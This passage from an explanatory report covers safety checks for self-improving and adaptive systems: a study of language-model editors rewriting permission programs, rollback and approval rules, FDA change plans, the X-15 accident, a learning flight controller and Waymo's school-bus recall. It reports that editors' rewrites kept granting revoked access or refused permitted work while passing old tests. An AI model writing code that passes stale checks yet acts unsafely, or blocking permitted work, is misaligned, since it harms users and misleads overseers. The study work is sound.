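The monitor's true precision may be even lower, because its alarms were scored against the labels of the automated judge, which overcounted failures. In the audit, people confirmed 62% of the judge's reported failures for the medical practice and 29% for the registrar. If the same shares held for the alarms that the judge counted as correct, only about 33% of the monitor's medical alarms and 12% of its registrar alarms would concern real failures.

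False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary work, where violations are rarer than in a set of difficult probes. Suppose 30% of the medical test cases were violations. A recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.54 would then mean that the monitor flagged about 35% of the harmless cases. In an office where 1% of requests led to a violation, it would raise about 97 correct alarms and 3,500 false ones per 10,000 requests. Staff would have too many to review. Answering the flagged requests without memory would be more practical, at least when the agent doesn't need its memory to answer well.

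### When an old pass no longer counts

After an alarm, the operator must decide what to run next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that language models repeatedly rewrote to make them cheaper to run.

One such program performs protected actions, such as opening a file, for people who have permission. The original version checks permission before every action, and each check takes 12 units of work. An improved version, which passes every test, stores the answer and checks again only if the version number on the user's access token has changed. Looking up that number takes 1 unit, so checking ten requests takes about 22 units instead of 120.

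The service then introduces delegated permission, which lets a manager pass access on to an assistant. If the manager loses access, the assistant should lose it too, but the version number on the assistant's token doesn't change, so the improved program keeps opening files for the assistant. The original program queries the service each time and correctly denies access. Retention holds but sufficiency fails, as on the wet warehouse floor.

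Zhang and colleagues used three language models as editors: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. They ran 72 histories, each a chain of program versions. After four rounds of editing, they introduced a new rule, either delegated permission or a similar one. The simulator recorded each protected action itself, so a program couldn't hide one by leaving it out of its output. The table shows how three possible choices of program would have behaved immediately after the rule changed.

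| Program | Unsafe | Fully correct | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version in use | 22 | 29 | 21 |
| The latest version to pass all the old tests | 20 | 37 | 15 |
| The original version | 0 | 72 | 0 |

All 22 unsafe programs in use came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had edited 24 of the histories. Sonnet's programs tended to refuse work they should have done, and Qwen's stayed correct. The middle row shows that an operator who simply rolled back to the last version that passed its tests would have put an unsafe program into service in 20 of the 72 histories, because those tests did not cover the new rule.

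Old scores can also keep a bad program in use long after better ones exist. In another experiment, the editors worked within OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems that store earlier programs with their scores and choose among them. The rule changed after eight rounds. In 22 of 48 histories, the stored scores kept an unsafe program in first place through round 100, although each of those archives held a correct alternative. When the experimenters ranked the same programs by their results on the current tests, the top-ranked program passed in all 48 histories.

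Rolling back a program can also leave it with the wrong score. In Qin and colleagues' robot system, restoring an old version didn't restore the record of its best reward, so later comparisons could use the removed version's score.

Re-testing protects only against what the new tests cover. Zhang and colleagues also ran the programs on separate tests that combined events in new ways. By round 100, the programs chosen by their old scores were unsafe in 24 of the 48 histories, while those chosen by current tests were unsafe in 6.

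The operator's choice of programs to re-test also matters. Re-testing only the programs that the editor would work from left the same 22 of the 72 histories unsafe at the end, because the old scores still determined which program ran. Re-testing the programs that would run removed all 22 failures on the standard tests, even if the editor was still working from an unsafe program.

### What runs after a rejection

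Most approval gates, including Qin and colleagues', keep the current version if the new one fails. This is sensible only if the current version is safe. If the current version has already failed, rejecting its replacement keeps a system with a known fault in use.

Zhang and colleagues tested this without changing any rules. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 unsafe programs, and each editor proposed two repairs per program. Both proposals failed the tests in 6 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the usual rule left the unsafe program running, while restoring the original version instead ended the unsafe behaviour. In a longer experiment, the running program and both proposed replacements failed the tests 346 times, and the same unsafe code kept running each time. The rule was at fault every time, although a better editor would have made such cases rarer, since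 345 of them came from Qwen's histories.

An operator can respond to a failed version by rolling back to an earlier one, re-testing the stored versions, or pausing the system. Rolling back is fastest because the old version already exists, but it may restore a program that is unsafe under the new conditions. Re-testing before restoring takes longer, but it finds a version that passes the current tests if one exists. Pausing protects people when no version passes, but the system does no useful work while it is paused.

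These responses work best together. In 24 further histories, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program wrong, including the originals, so there was no correct version to roll back to. The editors produced a correct program after one round in 23 histories and after two rounds in the other. During that extra round, the usual rule ran an unsafe program, while the rule that paused when no program passed ran none.

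Pausing is simpler for software than for robots. A file service can refuse requests for an hour, but a robot that stops in front of a reversing forklift is not safe, so it needs a tested way to reach a safe place when paused. Rollback is also weaker for robots, because the machine's tyres may have worn since the old policy last ran.

While the system is paused or running an older version, the editor still has to produce a repair. Zhang and colleagues found that after six rounds with the weaker editors, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe when the editor kept revising the failed code, compared with only one when it started again from the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the programs either way.

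Testing only the final version of a system can miss harm caused by earlier versions. In the longer experiment, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, but in 39 of them an unsafe program had run earlier. An investigator therefore needs a record of which version ran when, as well as the latest test results.

### What the extra checks cost

The main experiment followed 288 histories in four kinds of permission task. When the editors kept improving the current program with only partial testing for the first three rounds, the final programs cost 61% less to run on average than the originals, but only 193 of the 288 were fully correct. Testing every version in full from the start made all 288 correct and still reduced the running cost by 43%. Rolling back to versions that passed the current tests gave almost the same result. A guard that blocked unauthorised actions, much like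 a shield, prevented every unsafe outcome, but 35 final programs were still not fully correct because a program could fail to do work it was permitted to do.

These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version did only one batch of work before being replaced, testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including tests, was about 63 to 65% of the cost of running the originals. A system that changes every few hours therefore has to do a lot of work between updates to justify full testing each time.

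Zhang and colleagues' results depend on having a correct original program and reliable tests. Both are easier to get for a permission check, which has a right answer for every request, than for a robot's driving policy. An old policy can fail on a new floor, just as the improved program failed under the new rule, and the developers may have no version that passes.

### Approving changes in advance

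Outside regulators face the same problem as developers, but their reviews take longer. A company that sells medical software in the United States must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the software learns, the company might have to apply again for every retrained version.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for a set of future changes in advance. The company can then release each update without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The more detailed 2024 version recommends setting the pass marks for tests before the changes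 are made, and assessing the changes' benefits, risks and ways to reduce those risks. It covers both updates that need human review and those that software installs automatically.

Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs, and the company expects clinics to buy new cameras. Its plan might allow retraining on images from those cameras, provided that each new version still finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed test set. (The example and the pass mark are invented.) A version that found 91% would fail, and the company couldn't lower the mark afterwards to pass it. Using the software for a different disease would be outside the plan and generally need a new application.

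The FDA's approach also includes two protections that Qin and colleagues' gate lacked. The first is that test data should be separate from the training data and should generally come from several other sites, which makes it harder for a version to pass just because it suits one clinic. The second applies to a common approval route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so a series of small, permitted changes can't gradually lower the standard for the next device.

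The guidance is not binding, but a law passed in December 2022 allows companies to make changes under an approved plan. The law also lets the FDA require a company to notify people if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

A plan can only set pass marks for faults someone has thought of. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy, the April update could have met every condition. These plans also deal with changes to the product, but the permission program became unsafe when the service around it changed. A plan for the warehouse robot would therefore need to list changes in the building that require a new test, such as a new floor coating or forklift route, even if nobody has updated the robot.

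## Learning from aircraft and robotaxi deployments

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what changed. When a deployed machine fails, several things have often changed at once, and investigators have to work out which mattered. The cases of a rocket plane, a business jet and a fleet of robotaxis show how hard this can be. For each, it helps to ask what changed after testing, which safety property failed or held, how people noticed, and what remains unknown.

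### How the third X-15 adapted

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It dropped from under a bomber's wing, climbed to the edge of space and glided back. Its tail surfaces steered by pushing against the air, so they had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of the climb and a strong effect lower down. Two of the three X-15s corrected unwanted rotation with settings the pilot selected, while the third adjusted its settings automatically.

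The setting is called the gain. It determines how far the tail surfaces move for a given difference between the rotation the pilot asked for and the rotation the aircraft has. A simplified calculation shows why the gain has to change with altitude. If $e$ is the error in the rate of rotation, $K$ is the gain and $L$ is the effect of the surfaces, one correction leaves an error of

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - KL)\,e.$$

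In thin air, $L$ might be 0.05, and a gain of 10 halves the error each time. If $L$ rises to 0.25 in denser air and the gain stays at 10, the error is multiplied by −1.5 each time. An error of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25, so the aircraft's swings grow. They die out only if the gain falls below 8.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the aircraft found this limit in flight. The control system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset size. Engineers therefore didn't need to know accurately in advance how the aircraft would respond to the air. The rule for changing the gain stayed fixed, so this adaptation was much narrower than retraining a neural network.

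The system flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about as highly as the conventional system in dense air and higher in thin air, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. But it had known weaknesses. Electrical noise or sharp stick movements could push the gain too low, and slack in the mechanical linkage could leave it too high during descent. On two flights, large signals overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation that should have brought the gain down. Pitch corrections then used all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

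The adaptation could also hide faults, much as a shield can hide a policy's forgetting. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic parts failed in flight, partly because the gain compensated for the failures.

### The last flight

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline that lets readers separate the electrical fault, the pilot's situation and the adaptive system.

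| Time | Event | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53 | Electrical fault |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift right | Pilot and controls |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the steering rockets but leaves the adaptive system on | Pilot |
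| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | Loss of control |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive | Partial recovery |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system starts swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed | Adaptive system |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up | Structural failure |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that Adams had no reliable control while it lasted. The experiment was on its first high-altitude flight. Managers hadn't required a test of its equipment under flight-like conditions because they didn't consider the equipment critical to the flight. The first relevant change after testing was therefore new hardware rather than anything the gain system had learned.

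The pilot's role is more disputed. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board blamed the change of heading on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues also think the pilot misread the instrument, which had two display modes, and responded as if it were in the other mode. But they consider vertigo speculative, and find no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

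The adaptive system may have contributed before the spin as well as after it. Its gain helped determine when small steering rockets took over from the tail surfaces in thin air, so noise that lowered the gain could interrupt the rockets. Barshi and colleagues report that the rockets worked intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre.

Its part in the break-up is clearer. By the time the violent oscillation began, the arcing had been over for 44 seconds and the aircraft was out of the spin. According to NASA's biography of Adams, he still had a good chance of pulling out and setting up a landing. The oscillation prevented the system from reducing the gain as the air thickened, and 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up. The system had failed to provide stable control during re-entry, the property it was built for.

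Barshi and colleagues conclude that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation. Under the procedure, Adams should have switched it off when he took manual control, but he was dealing with several malfunctions and apparently forgot. An automatic handover, as in the Simplex architecture, wouldn't have depended on his memory, but it would have needed to detect the problem in time and switch to a controller that could handle the dive.

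People on the ground had warnings that the aircraft was malfunctioning. Its transmitted data became erratic as soon as the arcing began, Adams reported that malfunction lights had come on, and one controller noticed unusually large movements of the control system. But the control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, and at 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". Adams reported the spin 36 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear. After the accident, NASA added a heading display to the control room.

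### Rerunning the accident in simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested how much of the accident a control failure could explain. They simulated the X-15 and its adaptive controller, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

As in the real accident, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and went into a spin, and its gain system began to oscillate. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively, and it never recovered from the spin. The model had no pilot who could use spin-recovery techniques. The simulation therefore shows that a sudden loss of control effectiveness could produce much of the sequence, but it does not show that this loss occurred in the accident.

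Dydek and colleagues then replaced the old controller with a modern adaptive one, whose stability they could prove under stated assumptions. It accounted for the limits on the control surfaces' movement, and in simulation it completed the manoeuvre after the same failure. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. A simulation of one failure falls far short of supporting that conclusion, and a stability proof for the controls wouldn't have stopped a pilot from misreading an instrument.

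Nobody can repeat the flight with the same arcing and a fixed gain, so we don't know whether one of the other X-15s would also have gone into a spin. One accident is also too few to give a useful accident rate for adaptive control. When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the case in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), it was still the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

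### Reinforcement learning on a Citation jet

In more recent flight tests, a learning controller had a limited role on a crewed aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre use for research. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*. They call the flights the world's first demonstration of online reinforcement learning for automatic flight control on an aircraft in the large-aeroplane certification category.

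Learning took place only in the inner control loop, which receives a request to pitch or roll at a certain rate and moves the elevator, ailerons or rudder to achieve it. The controller estimates the aircraft's response to its controls 1,000 times a second. Twenty times a second, it updates its estimate of the future penalty for its actions, which depends on errors in following the request and on control effort.

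The estimate of the aircraft's response forgets quickly by design. In the pitch controller, each measurement counts for 0.99593 times as much as the next one, so a measurement from one second ago has a relative weight of

$$0.99593^{1000} \approx 0.017.$$

Quick forgetting helps if a fault suddenly changes how the aircraft flies, because old measurements would mislead the controller. It also makes a test of one set of learned values weak evidence about the values in use a few seconds later. As with the X-15, a safety claim for this controller has to cover the learning rule and the conditions in which it works.

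Engineers could run the learning in two ways. In one, the controller learned how the aircraft responded, then how to control it, and then flew with both sets of values frozen, which left a fixed controller that engineers could examine. In the other, the controller spent 20 seconds learning only the aircraft's response, then kept adapting both sets of values so that it could respond to changes.

The learned controller acted through an experimental fly-by-wire system, which moves the control surfaces by electrical command. The aircraft also had conventional controls linked to the pilots' yoke and pedals. The pilots controlled airspeed because the aircraft had no automatic throttle. Engineers monitored critical data live and had a separate computer for changing the controller's switches and settings.

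Before the flights, the engineers moved in stages from simulation to the real aircraft on the ground. In one simulation, they compared three airspeeds between 85 and 105 metres per second and found larger errors at lower speeds. They therefore made the penalty for errors depend on the air pressure caused by the aircraft's motion, and used this version in flight.

They also searched automatically for the combination of modelling errors that made the controller perform worst, then retuned it for that case. The search varied control effectiveness by up to 10% in either direction. That range is sensible for modelling errors in a fully working aircraft, but it is far smaller than the 80% loss in the X-15 simulation.

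Konatala and colleagues list 15 requirements and report checking 11 of them in simulations, ground tests or flights. These include following the requested rates, giving consistent results and adapting to changes in the aircraft's configuration. Extending the flaps or landing gear changes how an aircraft flies, so the engineers used it to test indirectly whether the controller could adapt to a fault.

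The four unchecked requirements covered turbulence and wind, the speed and accuracy of the controller's response, handling qualities, and engine failure. The flights therefore show that a controller can learn in real time on this kind of aircraft, but not that it can save one after a serious fault, which is the reason for developing it. Konatala and colleagues noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not, at the time, certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace.

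### Waymo's school-bus update

Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, changed when the company developed a new version of the driving software and sent it to the fleet. Its recall filing describes these central updates but no learning by the cars on the road. The case is still useful for on-site adaptation because it shows how an update can break a behaviour and how hard it can be to judge a repair.

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users'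 intentions. This version could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

The get-out-of-the-way feature had been present earlier without causing this behaviour. The fault arose from the feature's interaction with the new predictions, so a test of the feature alone could have missed it.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the broad release. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 traffic citations and no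 collisions linked to the fault.

All 12 citations came before Waymo finished installing the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to. But more Waymo cars passed stopped buses, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

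One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked the assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Human backup needs testing too, including with questions that are easy to get wrong.

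### What the recall query can establish

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the correction complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is a step in an investigation, not a finding that the correction failed.

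Waymo responded that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this statement and notes that the total number of incidents is marked confidential in NHTSA's document.

Both statements can be true, because Waymo's covers citations since March and the regulator's covers incidents since the previous November. An incident may not lead to a citation, and school buses run less during the summer holidays.

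Knowing that most incidents came after the correction isn't enough to tell whether it helped. Suppose the fleet had 12 incidents in the two months before the correction and 13 in the following year. Most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to about 1. To judge the change, the regulator would need to know how often cars met stopped school buses in each period, and to separate the original fault from later ones, such as the assistant's wrong answer. The later incidents do show that the correction didn't end the cars' failures around school buses.

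### What an incident report needs to record

None of these cases shows how often robots that learn on site injure people. The X-15 adapted its gains by a fixed rule, the Citation flew as a supervised experiment, and the Waymo case concerned central updates. A search of accident reports could easily miss injuries caused by on-site learning. If a warehouse robot hit someone on a wet floor, the report might mention the floor but not an update that had raised the robot's speed two days earlier. Either the floor or the update might have caused the collision alone, or it might have taken both.

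To separate adaptation from other causes, a report would need to record:

- the exact version in use, including its weights, memory, tools and settings, and the last version that passed its tests
- every change between those versions, with its date and the data that led to it
- the sensor readings, the proposed action, the action carried out, and any intervention by a shield or a person
- the conditions at the site, compared with those in the safety claim
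- how many hours, trips or approaches each version completed, including those without incidents
- the results of putting both versions through the same situation

The first item is easier for a centrally updated fleet. Waymo could identify the affected cars because it owned them and knew which release each one was running. If every robot learned separately, a release date wouldn't identify a robot's weights, so the operator would need a saved copy of each robot's weights. For a controller like the Citation's, which changes many times a second, investigators would need a continuous log. The Citation's engineers recorded the raw sensor data and the controller's data.

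The final comparison is also limited, because replaying the recorded sensor readings to the old version works only until that version chooses a different action. After that, the machine would have been somewhere else, so the later readings no longer apply. Investigators then need a simulation, and they should report where it fails to reproduce the real incident, as Dydek and colleagues did with the X-15's wing-rocking and its recovery from the spin.
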